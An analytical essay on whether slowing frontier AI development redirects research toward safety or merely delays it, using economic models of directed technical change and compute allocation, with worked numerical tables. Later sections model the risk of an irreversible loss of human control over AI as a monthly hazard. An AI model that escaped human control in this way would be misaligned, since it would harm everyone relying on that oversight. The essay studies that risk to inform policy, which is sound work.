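# Does slowing frontier AI shift research toward safety or only delay it?

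## What it means to redirect research rather than postpone it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date and the work of building them. Calls to slow that work go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed entirely by employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. It had more than 1,200 signatures a day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later 1,386, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wanted the option of a slowdown, rather than a slowdown as such, to "buy time"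 for dealing with new risks, security and oversight.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the signers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the early calls for a pause made little sense because they ran into the problem "what would you do with the extra time?" He would use the time to advance alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, and he thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, make the time useful. This assumes that the time goes into alignment. A slowdown could instead leave the labs doing the same mix of work at a lower rate, so that each new level of capability would arrive later but no safer.

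Some supporters want the time for something other than research. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, spoke of giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise defends slower progress as a way to let cyberdefenders and legislators keep up, with or without new safety rules for the labs. Delay alone could deliver much of that, so a slowdown that leaves research unchanged could still have value, although it would not achieve what Amodei wants from it.

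"Pacing" can mean either postponing research or redirecting it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, uses the word to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while still deploying AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) includes redirection in its definition: past a risk threshold, resources should move from dangerous automated research to wider use of AI or to making such research safer. Under Parrack's definition, pacing may or may not benefit safety research.

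### Capability research, safety research and the work that is both

Capability research is work that mainly makes AI models able to do more, such as training stronger models or finding better training methods. Safety research is work that mainly makes models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, testing, and interpretability, which tries to explain or predict a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Both kinds use people, money and compute. In this debate, compute mostly means the specialized chips that train, study and run models, though LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that it is an umbrella term.

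The direction of a lab's research is how the lab divides its effort among kinds of research, which is separate from how fast the research goes. In an economic model from Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab splits its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, with baseline shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The lab can slow all its research without changing direction. It can also move chips from customers to safety research, which changes the direction without slowing capability research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for policy in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He separates safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

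Much research advances both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give several examples in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Training a language model on people's preferences can count as safety work, but users prefer smarter models, so the same training can raise general ability. Making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, which is a capability. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, improves accuracy and also makes models more robust and easier to monitor. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unwanted capability gains from safety work "capabilities externalities". They want researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general ability, and to judge it by the balance.

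A regulator that limits capability research needs a simple rule that works even though labs would have a reason to relabel that research as safety work. Two proposals address this problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. They count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, but admit that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects most research to be a mixture that no outside inspector could reliably sort. It would therefore require labs to publish their safety research, so that any capability work done under the safety budget would also help their competitors.

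### A worked example

Suppose a lab does 90 units of capability research and 10 units of safety research a year, and the next capability level needs 180 more units of capability research. At full speed, the lab reaches that level in two years and does 20 units of safety research along the way. If it halves its capability research to 45 units a year, it takes four years, and the amount of safety research done by then depends on whether that research also slows, continues at the same pace or speeds up.

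| What the lab does | Years to the next level | Safety work done by then | Safety's share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on at full speed | 2 | 20 units | 10% |
| Halves all research | 4 | 20 units | 10% |
| Halves capability research, leaves the freed units idle | 4 | 40 units | 18% |
| Halves capability research, moves the freed units to safety | 4 | 220 units | 55% |

Halving all research only postpones the next level, which arrives two years late with the lab knowing no more about how to make it safe. Moving the 45 freed units into safety research is redirection. Leaving those units idle fits neither term well, because safety research continues at its old rate for twice as long. The lab therefore does twice as much of it before reaching the next level, even though nobody switched to safety work.

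The pattern in the table follows from two rates. If the next level needs K units of capability research, and the lab does c units of capability research and s units of safety research a year, the lab reaches that level after K/c years with K × s/c units of safety work done. For a given K, the amount of safety work depends only on the ratio s/c. A slowdown that shrinks both rates by the same factor therefore delays the next level without changing how much safety work is done before it arrives.

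Safety's share of research can be misleading, though. In the idle case it rises from 10 to 18 percent (10 units out of 55) only because the total shrank. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would expect its published measurements to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing. If it halved the compute for all its other research and left safety unchanged, safety's share would rise from 6 to 11 percent. Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less of it than training frontier models does, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*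 (2026).

Freed chips will seldom sit idle, because a lab can earn money by using them to serve customers. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a lab whose capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. Customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while research without significant capability effects rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which helps safety research little more than leaving it idle would. The ratio s/c still rises about ninefold, mainly because c falls so far.

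These figures assume constant returns, so half the effort yields half the progress, and the hundredth unit of safety work is worth as much as the first. Gan instead assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its original level. If the units in the example are compute and the same rule applies to both kinds of research, the slowed lab reaches the next level in 2.8 years instead of four. Halving everything still gives the equivalent of 20 units of safety work at full speed, but the idle case gives 28 instead of 40, and moving the freed compute to safety gives about 66 instead of 220. The ranking of the three options stays the same, but the gains over halving everything are much smaller.

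When some safety work happens outside the lab, slowing the lab increases the total done before the next level. Suppose university researchers contribute 5 units a year whatever the lab does. At full speed, the world has 30 units by the next level. If the lab halves the pace of all its work, the world has 40, because the university researchers have twice as long to work. This calculation assumes that a unit of safety work on today's model is worth as much as a unit on next year's stronger one, which is harder to determine.

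### Three tests for the evidence

Historical cases and company records do not come in units of safety work. Three questions can stand in for the arithmetic.

*Did effort move?* Effort has moved if people, money or compute have left one kind of research for another, measured in absolute amounts rather than shares. The idle lab fails this test even though its safety share nearly doubles. A lab that relabels its capability projects as safety work can appear to pass, so this test is not enough on its own.

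*Was there more safety knowledge at the same capability level?* Safety knowledge is the stock of results that make present and later models less dangerous. The comparison has to hold capability fixed, because comparing by date makes any delay look better than it is. A lab that halves everything can announce new safety results in each of its four years, but it ends with the same 20 units it would have had anyway. The idle lab passes this test, with 40 units.

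*Did the change last after the slowdown ended?* Suppose the idle lab slows down for only two years, which leaves 90 units of capability research to do. If it then goes back to 90 units a year, it reaches the next level after three years in all, with 30 units of safety work done. If it has stockpiled enough chips during the slowdown to do 180 units a year, it gets there after two and a half years with 25 units, barely better than never slowing down. AI Futures Project warns of this danger when it calls compute held back under an international agreement "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast advance once the agreement collapses. Researchers who moved to safety can also return to capability research, though the results they produced in the meantime remain.

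### What a slowdown restricts

Larsen and Dean observe that any measure that slows AI must either reduce an input to research or make labs use their inputs less efficiently. The input a measure reduces largely determines which row of the table it resembles.

The broadest measures stop nearly all frontier research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a measure to prevent the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project proposes a temporary halt, which a government could enforce by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would also stop compute-heavy safety research in the labs. The group would like to exempt safety research but expects it to be hard to distinguish from capability research. A cap on capability research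 alone avoids much of this problem, because it lowers c and leaves s free to rise. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven acceleration of AI research by a year.

Limits on large training runs, such as those the Future of Life Institute asked for, restrict research much less than they seem to. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that final training runs take only a small fraction of what companies spend on research compute. Its central estimate for the Chinese company MiniMax, leaving out one model family, is about 12 percent. The experiments that lead up to such runs can continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, with other research carrying on. In the model, dangerous capabilities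 arrived a median of two to three days later, which leaves very little extra time.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing resources. A general shortage of chips would limit safety experiments as well as capability experiments, so without further rules it would probably slow both rather than shift research toward safety. Safety work that needs little compute would suffer less, and labs would have a strong reason to look for ways to use their chips more efficiently.

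A block on releasing models to the public restricts neither safety nor capabilities research, and it may free chips that would have served customers. Restrictions on using new models inside the lab can slow research, because AI now does a good part of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a stop or a pause but proposes speed limits, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a significantly stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones. His wording would let the lab use the new model for safety research immediately. AI Futures Project suggests a longer lag, of perhaps nine months, on models used for AI research and development. It would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if labs gamed it, which would slow safety research too.

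Leicht adds safety gates, which let development continue only after a lab has met a safety standard. These come closest to redirecting research by design, since a lab that wants to move faster has to do safety work first. AI Futures Project favours such a gate in principle but warns that it would reward labs for keeping near-term risk low and might do little for long-run alignment research.

### How a natural experiment works

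Nobody can run the same AI industry twice, once slowed and once at full speed, and compare the results. Economists who face this problem look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects one group and leaves a similar group alone. Suppose one country suddenly restricts a laboratory technique, and papers there on an alternative technique rise from 100 a year to 130. If such papers rose from 100 to 120 in a comparable country with no restriction, then 20 of the 30 extra papers would probably have appeared anyway, and the restriction accounts for about 10. This reasoning holds only if the number of papers would have grown equally in both countries without the restriction. It also fails if the restriction affects the comparison country. For example, if the restricted scientists move there to keep using the old technique, that country no longer shows what would have happened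 without the restriction.

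## Economic models of what makes research change direction

Directed technical change is the branch of economics that models why inventors work on one technology rather than another. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, traces it to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In Acemoglu's model, researchers choose between two fields according to what each one pays. He applies the model to energy, medicine and automation. It fits safety research only loosely, but it distinguishes slowdowns that would change the direction of research from those that would change only its pace.

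### Where scientists go

In Acemoglu's model, two technologies each make a different product, and buyers want a mix of both. A fixed number of scientists choose which technology to improve. A scientist who invents a new machine owns it and profits by selling it at a markup, so scientists go where an invention earns more. As they crowd into one technology, its product becomes plentiful and cheap, and the next invention there earns less. They stop moving when an invention earns the same in both technologies.

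Let technology 1 be safety and technology 2 be capability. Let n be the level of capability technology divided by the level of safety technology. A lower n means more safety technology at any given level of capability.

How much an invention earns depends on two effects. The market-size effect draws inventors to the technology with more users, because they can sell more there. The price effect draws them to the technology that lags, because its product is scarce and sells for a high price. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one technology's product can replace the other's. If σ is above one, the products are substitutes, like electricity from coal and from wind, and the market-size effect is stronger. If σ is below one, they are complements, like engines and brakes, and the price effect is stronger. Strictly, Acemoglu's σ measures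 substitution between the workers who use each technology, but it is above one exactly when the products are substitutes.

Past research also affects the direction of new research. Acemoglu represents this path dependence with a number, δ, between zero and one. When δ is zero, a field benefits as much from the other field's past advances as from its own. When δ is near one, it benefits almost entirely from its own, so further progress is easier in the field that is already ahead.

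Setting the returns in the two fields equal gives the equilibrium ratio:

n = [ (η₂/η₁) × (q₂/q₁)^(−(σ−1)(1−α)/(αβσ)) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ) × M ]^(σ/(1−δσ))

Here η is the productivity of scientists in each field raised to the power 1−δ, q is the price of the resource that each product needs (such as fuel or chips), and L is the number of workers who use each technology. M collects the terms for markups and buyers' tastes. The resource accounts for a share 1−α of production costs, and β is labour's share of the rest.

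### Fewer scientists, same direction

The total number of scientists does not appear in the formula. Scientists compare pay in the two fields, and halving their number does not by itself make either field pay relatively more. In the dynamic version of the model, halving the number of scientists halves the growth rate of both technologies once they are growing at the same rate. Each capability level then arrives later with the same safety technology as before, so the effect is only delay. The result would still hold if the number of scientists depended on their pay, because the returns in the two fields would still have to be equal.

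Acemoglu's model also implies that removing capability researchers can shrink safety research without changing its share of the total. Suppose a country has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and an immigration rule sends 45 of the capability researchers home. Safety's share would rise from 10 to 18 percent if the other 55 stayed in their fields. In the model, however, capability research pays better once fewer people do it, so safety researchers switch until the nine-to-one split returns. That leaves about 49.5 researchers in capability and 5.5 in safety, so safety research has shrunk by almost half. To prevent this, a policy has to limit capability research directly or change what the two fields pay.

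### Making capability more expensive

Suppose the price of the resource doubles for capability but not for safety. Take α = β = 0.8, so that the resource makes up a fifth of production costs, and δ = 0.3. These values are illustrative; the studies of past price shocks discussed later give measured ones.

With σ = 1.5, the exponent on the price ratio is −0.5 × 0.2 / (0.64 × 0.55), or about −0.28. Doubling the price therefore multiplies n by 2^−0.28, or about 0.82, which shifts research toward safety. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.64 × 0.85), or about 0.18, so the same doubling multiplies n by about 1.14 and shifts research toward capability.

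The reversal depends on how much the price of capability rises. Doubling the resource price raises the cost of the capability product by about 15 percent. If buyers can easily switch, the product's price relative to safety's rises by only about 10 percent. Capability inventions then earn about 7 percent less relative to safety inventions, so scientists leave capability research. If buyers cannot do without capability, they bid its relative price up by about 32 percent, more than the cost has risen. Capability inventions then earn about 24 percent more relative to safety inventions, so scientists move into capability research. The hope that expensive chips will push AI research toward safety therefore depends on buyers being able to substitute away from capability.

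The table compares this price increase with other changes, using the same values. At the start, safety has 10 percent of the scientists.

| Change | n if σ = 1.5 | Safety's share of scientists | n if σ = 0.5 | Safety's share of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of scientists | × 1 | 10% | × 1 | 10% |
| Double the resource price for both | × 1 | 10% | × 1 | 10% |
| Double the resource price for capability | × 0.82 | 11% | × 1.14 | 9% |
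| Halve the productivity of capability scientists | × 0.27 | 15% | × 0.75 | 8% |
| Double what a safety invention earns | × 0.15 | 29% | × 0.67 | 13% |

In Acemoglu's model, production uses the resource and research uses only scientists. AI labs use chips for both production and research. A higher price for the chips that serve customers resembles the third row, while a limit on the compute available for capability experiments is closer to the fourth, because it makes each capability researcher less productive. If safety and capability are complements, the price increase raises n, while the research limit lowers it.

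With complements, the research limit also moves scientists and technology in opposite directions. Scientists move into capability research because it has become the bottleneck, but too few move to offset the lower productivity of scientists there. Society ends up with more safety technology at each capability level, but a smaller share of its scientists work on safety. Someone who counted only researchers would conclude that the policy had backfired.

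Raising the reward for safety inventions works in both columns and is the strongest measure in the table, although the 0.15 in its row depends heavily on assuming that buyers will readily accept safety in place of capability.

### When a temporary push lasts

These calculations hold only if δ is less than 1/σ. Below that threshold, the price effect pulling scientists back to the lagging field is stronger than the path dependence pulling them toward the leading one, so research settles into a stable mix. Close to the threshold, small changes in returns shift the mix a lot. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.6 instead of 0.3, doubling capability's resource price would cut n to about a third of its old value.

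Above the threshold, a mixed equilibrium either does not exist or is unstable, and research ends up in only one field from almost any starting point. Small price changes usually don't redirect research, because the leading field is still more profitable. A large enough push can move all research to the other field. Since δ is below one, this can happen only with substitutes. With complements, research never all moves into one field in Acemoglu's model, because the lagging field always becomes valuable enough to attract research.

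If path dependence is below the threshold, research returns to its old mix once a temporary slowdown ends. Acemoglu proves that all scientists then work in whichever field is behind its long-run position until the old ratio returns. If a two-year subsidy had given safety a lead, all scientists would work on capability until that lead was gone. From then on, safety technology would be as advanced at each level of capability as it would have been without the subsidy. A temporary policy can redirect research permanently only where path dependence is strong, and there a weak policy might not redirect it at all.

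### Clean and dirty technology

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models the case of strongest path dependence, where each field builds only on its own past. A clean and a dirty sector both supply inputs to the economy, and dirty production damages the environment. Dirty technology starts ahead. If the inputs are substitutes and the government does nothing, all research goes into dirty technology, its lead grows, and the environment eventually collapses past recovery. The action needed to prevent this depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If one third of income goes to machines, as the paper assumes, the action needed changes at elasticities of 1 and 1.5.

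At 1.5 or above, the inputs are strong substitutes, and a temporary subsidy to clean research can be enough. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists keep working on it without the subsidy and dirty production stops growing. This works only if the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition. The best policy combines the subsidy with a temporary tax on dirty production.

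When the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty goods is between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves all research to the clean sector permanently, but it does not prevent the environmental disaster. Cleaner technology makes the whole economy more productive, which also makes the dirty sector's machines cheaper, so dirty production keeps growing even though nobody is improving dirty technology. Only permanent regulation stops that growth. A slowdown in frontier AI could therefore redirect research toward safety without averting the harm.

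When the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is below 1, the inputs are complements. Research goes first to the lagging clean sector and then to both sectors. A temporary subsidy does not change the long-run split of research between them. The economy cannot grow unless dirty production grows too, so the only way to avoid disaster is to end long-run growth.

The model pairs a tax with a subsidy because there are two separate problems to correct. Dirty production does damage now, which a tax on it reduces. Scientists also ignore how much their work will help later scientists in the same field, which a research subsidy corrects. A tax alone can correct both problems, because shrinking the dirty market also makes dirty research less profitable. But the tax then has to be much higher than current damage alone would justify. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 10, a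 government relying on the tax alone had to start with a rate 40 times as high as one that also used the subsidy. By the same logic, a government that slowed capability research enough to make safety research attractive by comparison would give up far more than one that also funded safety research directly.

Delay is expensive in this model because the dirty sector keeps pulling ahead. Suppose that a five-year period of research improves a technology by 10 percent and that the elasticity is 3. The formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues then give these costs of switching:

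| Dirty technology's lead | Initial subsidy to clean research profits | Periods the subsidy must last | Periods of clean research needed to match one period of normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 160% | 8 | 3 |
| 4 times | 555% | 15 | 5 |
| 8 times | about 1,550% | 23 | 10 |

In the paper's simulations, with an elasticity of substitution of 10 and a very low discount rate, waiting ten years reduced welfare as much as losing 8.5 percent of consumption in every period. Delay did more harm when substitution was easier, because progress in dirty technology during the wait adds little once the economy has switched to clean technology.

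For AI, this would be an argument for acting early, before capability research gets further ahead. The argument holds only if early safety research keeps its value and makes later safety research easier. If few safety results for today's models apply to next year's, the subsidy has to start over with each new model, and safety research never builds the lead that would let the subsidy end.

### Two paths that may both be harmful

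The clean and dirty model assumes that everyone knows which technology is dirty. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Joshua Gans, 2024; not the Gan cited earlier) drops that assumption, with AI in mind. In its model, scientists choose between two versions of a general-purpose technology. Either version may turn out to be harmful, and society learns this only by using it. Without regulation, scientists favour whichever version is ahead, even though they are free to work on the other, because another advance there can earn more.

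Gans finds that a planner should sometimes put more scientists on a research path already known to do harm, contrary to the common advice to spread research more evenly in case the leading path proves harmful. Suppose each advance on a path adds 10 units of value, and a harmful path does 12 units of damage however advanced it is. Path A has advanced once and has proved harmful, so using it loses 2 units. A second advance would raise its value to 20 and its net benefit to 8. Path B has not advanced yet, and a first advance there would be worth 10 minus the expected damage. If B has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, that comes to 6.4, so A should get more scientists. B should get more if the chance is below one in six. At 10 percent, for example, its first advance is worth 8.8.

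Gans then ranks four policies by the welfare they produce. A ban on further research into the harmful path does worst, because people keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good. A ban on using it does better. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as that ban, because people can still use an improved version if its benefits exceed its harm. Liability, which makes users and developers pay after harm occurs, does at least as well as the tax. The tax applies only to a path already shown to be harmful, so it pushes too much research to the untested one. Liability also makes people on the untested path consider the harm they might have to pay for.

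This case against advance restrictions is weaker for catastrophic AI than for ordinary harms. Gans recognises that liability works only up to what the responsible parties can pay, and nobody could compensate for a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a slowdown fear. He also notes that the case for a ban is stronger once the damage exceeds what further progress can make up for (more than 20 units in the example). Doubling down is worthwhile because the damage stays fixed while the benefits grow. If damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, another advance can never make a harmful technology beneficial. Many people who want a slowdown expect the danger to grow with capability, so the result offers little support for continuing with a dangerous design.

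Gans's model also leaves out safety research in the usual sense, because in the model no amount of research reduces the damage from a given path. It describes a choice between two designs for advanced AI better than a choice between capability and safety.

### How far the models fit AI safety

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, so it is only partly true that safety has no ordinary price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents lose the agencies money or damage their reputation, so they will pay for a safer model or train one themselves. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the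 value its safety work has for the agencies. Acemoglu's model still works for this kind of safety, with a lower return on safety work.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the profit model fails. Acemoglu and colleagues considered inventions that would help the environment recover or reduce the damage from all pollution at once. Everyone would benefit whether or not they had paid, so nobody in their model would work on these inventions without government support. Research that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe for everyone is much the same. If its private return is zero, the formula for n has no meaningful solution, and cutting the profits of capability research would not draw anyone into safety research until those profits also reached zero.

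Labs do some of this research anyway, for reasons that include conviction, reputation and fear of regulation. Acemoglu notes that scientists may prefer some work because it is exciting or builds a reputation, and that a model could treat this as a bias in how productive they believe each field to be. But lab salaries and foundation grants do not rise automatically when safety falls behind, so the price effect that pulls scientists toward the lagging field in his model is missing. Someone has to notice the gap and decide to fund the work to close it.

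**Safety results are often free to everyone.** The model can still apply, because inventors in the 2012 paper profit from their work for only one period before others can build on it freely, and that is enough to attract them. A lab could gain in the same way by keeping a safety method to itself for a few months, but it would lose most of that gain if it had to publish at once. AI Futures Project's proposal to make labs publish their safety research would therefore make that research less profitable. Gan notes that the group also wants labs to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research, and that requirement would then matter more.

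**Safety may complement capability.** In Acemoglu's 2023 model, this would put σ below one and reverse the effect of a price increase. Whether σ is above or below one depends on the kind of safety research. A new type of AI that did the same work with less danger would substitute for today's models, so the optimistic version of the clean and dirty story could apply to it. Most alignment and testing work aims to make the existing kind of model safer, so its value depends on people using those models.

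The 2012 paper has a variant closer to this second kind of work. In it, scientists make existing machines either more productive or less polluting, rather than replacing the dirty ones. Subsidies for reducing pollution still redirect research and prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent because cleaner machines never drive the others out of the market. The subsidies also slow long-run growth by taking scientists away from improving productivity. On this reading, safety research needs support for as long as capabilities keep advancing, and a pause of a few years would not be enough.

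These models assign every scientist to one technology or the other, which makes it harder to account for research that serves both safety and capability. In the 2023 version, scientists in each field can learn from the other field's past results, so spillovers between separate projects only change δ. But it can't represent a single project that advances both at once, like training a model on people's preferences. A safety subsidy for that kind of project might also pay for capability. In Gan's simulations, knowing whether such spillovers existed was worth more to a regulator than knowing whether safety research was especially unproductive.

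**Safety and capability use the same chips.** Acemoglu gives each technology its own resource price, but a general chip tax or shortage raises the price for both. If both use chips equally heavily, the price ratio stays the same and so does n. If safety research needs fewer chips, as Anthropic has suggested, a general increase would hurt capability more and act like a smaller price increase for capability alone. The model would still apply, including the reversal with complements.

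*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. For identical developers, more expensive compute lowers the risk of disaster only if this effect of performance on safety is strong enough. For example, if safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, every developer might halve the compute it spends on each. If a 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 1.5 percent, each developer's odds then improve by about 19 percent. If it lowers them by only 0.5 percent, the odds worsen by about 16 percent.

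The improvement in the favourable case comes entirely from weaker systems. Developers do less safety work than before, and the advantage disappears once they reach the old performance level unless they have done more safety work by then. Jensen and colleagues therefore show how a general constraint on compute could reduce danger for a while without redirecting research.

**Researchers and chips have other uses.** In Acemoglu's model, scientists work on one of two technologies and their total number is fixed, so everyone who leaves capability research goes to safety. Real researchers can move to robotics or finance, and labs can use their chips to serve customers. Lower returns to capability research would then send people and compute to the use with the next-highest return, which would often not be safety. A model of a slowdown needs to include at least this third option.

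**Labs are racing.** In Acemoglu's model, inventors share a market, and a lab that comes second can still sell its product. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed.

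In this model, unlike in Acemoglu's, total resources can affect how labs divide their effort. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk that comes with AGI, depending on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore find that an equal cut for every lab could make the eventual technology either safer or more dangerous. The claim that an equal cut only postpones research is reliable where researchers respond to relative pay, but much less reliable where labs are trying to beat one another.

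## Models of how a slowed AI lab divides its computing power

In Acemoglu's model, scientists work on whichever inventions pay best. Other models start from a lab's stock of compute and describe how a regulator, or the lab itself, divides it. They also track the risk month by month, so they can show when extra time makes AI safer and when it only prolongs exposure to a dangerous model.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one frontier lab during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab uses the split described earlier, with 50 percent of its compute going to capability, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and stronger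 models speed up capability research. Progress therefore starts slowly and accelerates, so the lab covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard per month from using a model of the current capability, and it rises as models get stronger. The hazard from each step up in capability is k, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A lab that moves half as fast faces twice as many months of h on the way to the next level, but the same total hazard from k. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards. The hazards of all the months add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability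 of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

Each month the lab adds 0.0861 × y(s) to its safety knowledge, where s is safety's share of compute and

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the lab's compute, the learning rate y is 1, and a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own (Gan's example is what a lab learns by studying the models it has deployed), so y is still 0.5 when safety research gets no compute. The returns to compute diminish quickly. The lab learns only 2.16 times as fast when safety research gets eleven times its usual share, and only 2.74 times as fast when it gets all of the lab's compute.

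Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by AI Futures Project: the 18 months, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40 percent probability if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are the group's judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data. Gan assumed the compute shares and the form of y(s), then chose the 0.0861 so that a 12-month pause would give the 40 percent probability. Many people think catastrophe is much less likely, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

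These formulas change the result of the earlier example, in which a lab halves its capability research. Cutting that research from 50 to 25 percent of compute now lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 22.1 months.

| What the lab does | Length of takeoff | Safety learning by the end, in months at the usual rate | Danger left after safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on at full speed | 18 months | 18 | 21% |
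| Halves capability and safety research | 22.1 months | 18.9 | 20% |
| Halves capability research only | 22.1 months | 22.1 | 15% |
| Halves capability research, moves the freed compute to safety | 22.1 months | 38.1 | 4% |

The last column gives the final model's danger as a percentage of what it would be with no safety knowledge, at the same pace of development. Halving all research still does almost nothing but delay the final model. It reduces the danger slightly, only because some of the learning needs no compute and continues at its old rate. Moving the freed compute to safety is again by far the best option, despite the diminishing returns.

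### One pause, four outcomes

Suppose the lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, then develops exactly as it would have done without the pause. Gan's equation for the cumulative hazard is

H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386 × e^(−12m)

where m is the safety knowledge the lab gains per month of the pause. The first term is the danger of waiting. It starts at 0.00235 a month, because the model the lab holds during the pause is still fairly safe, and falls as the lab learns. The second term is the danger still ahead. At full speed it is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability, and everything the lab learns during the pause reduces it.

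| During the pause | m | Danger of waiting | Danger ahead | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything about safety | 0 | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57% |
| Safety research continues at its usual rate | 0.086 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| The freed compute goes to safety research | 0.186 | 0.011 | 0.149 | 15% |

Gan fitted the model to the 40 percent figure, so it is an input rather than a finding. Gan also reports the 15 percent. The 76 and 57 percent come from putting the other learning rates into the same equation.

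A pause in which nobody learns anything is slightly worse than no pause. Continuing the usual safety research lowers the risk by 36 percentage points from there, and redirecting the freed compute lowers it by another 25. More of the benefit therefore comes from giving existing safety work an extra year than from expanding it. This ranking depends heavily on AI Futures Project's judgment that a year of ordinary safety research could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A less optimistic estimate would require a yield below 0.0861, and every row except the first would look worse.

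The 57 percent risk also depends on the assumption that half of all safety learning needs no compute. If all safety learning needed compute, a lab that used every chip to serve customers would learn nothing about safety, and the risk would be 76 percent.

The equation assumes that the lab's compute stays constant during the pause. If compute keeps growing, the lab resumes with more chips and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Gan works out the extreme case in which safety research never produces anything. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent, because waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage afterwards subtracts 0.201.

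This holds only if a gain in capability is equally dangerous no matter how fast the lab makes it. AI Futures Project's warning about "dry tinder" is a reason to doubt that.

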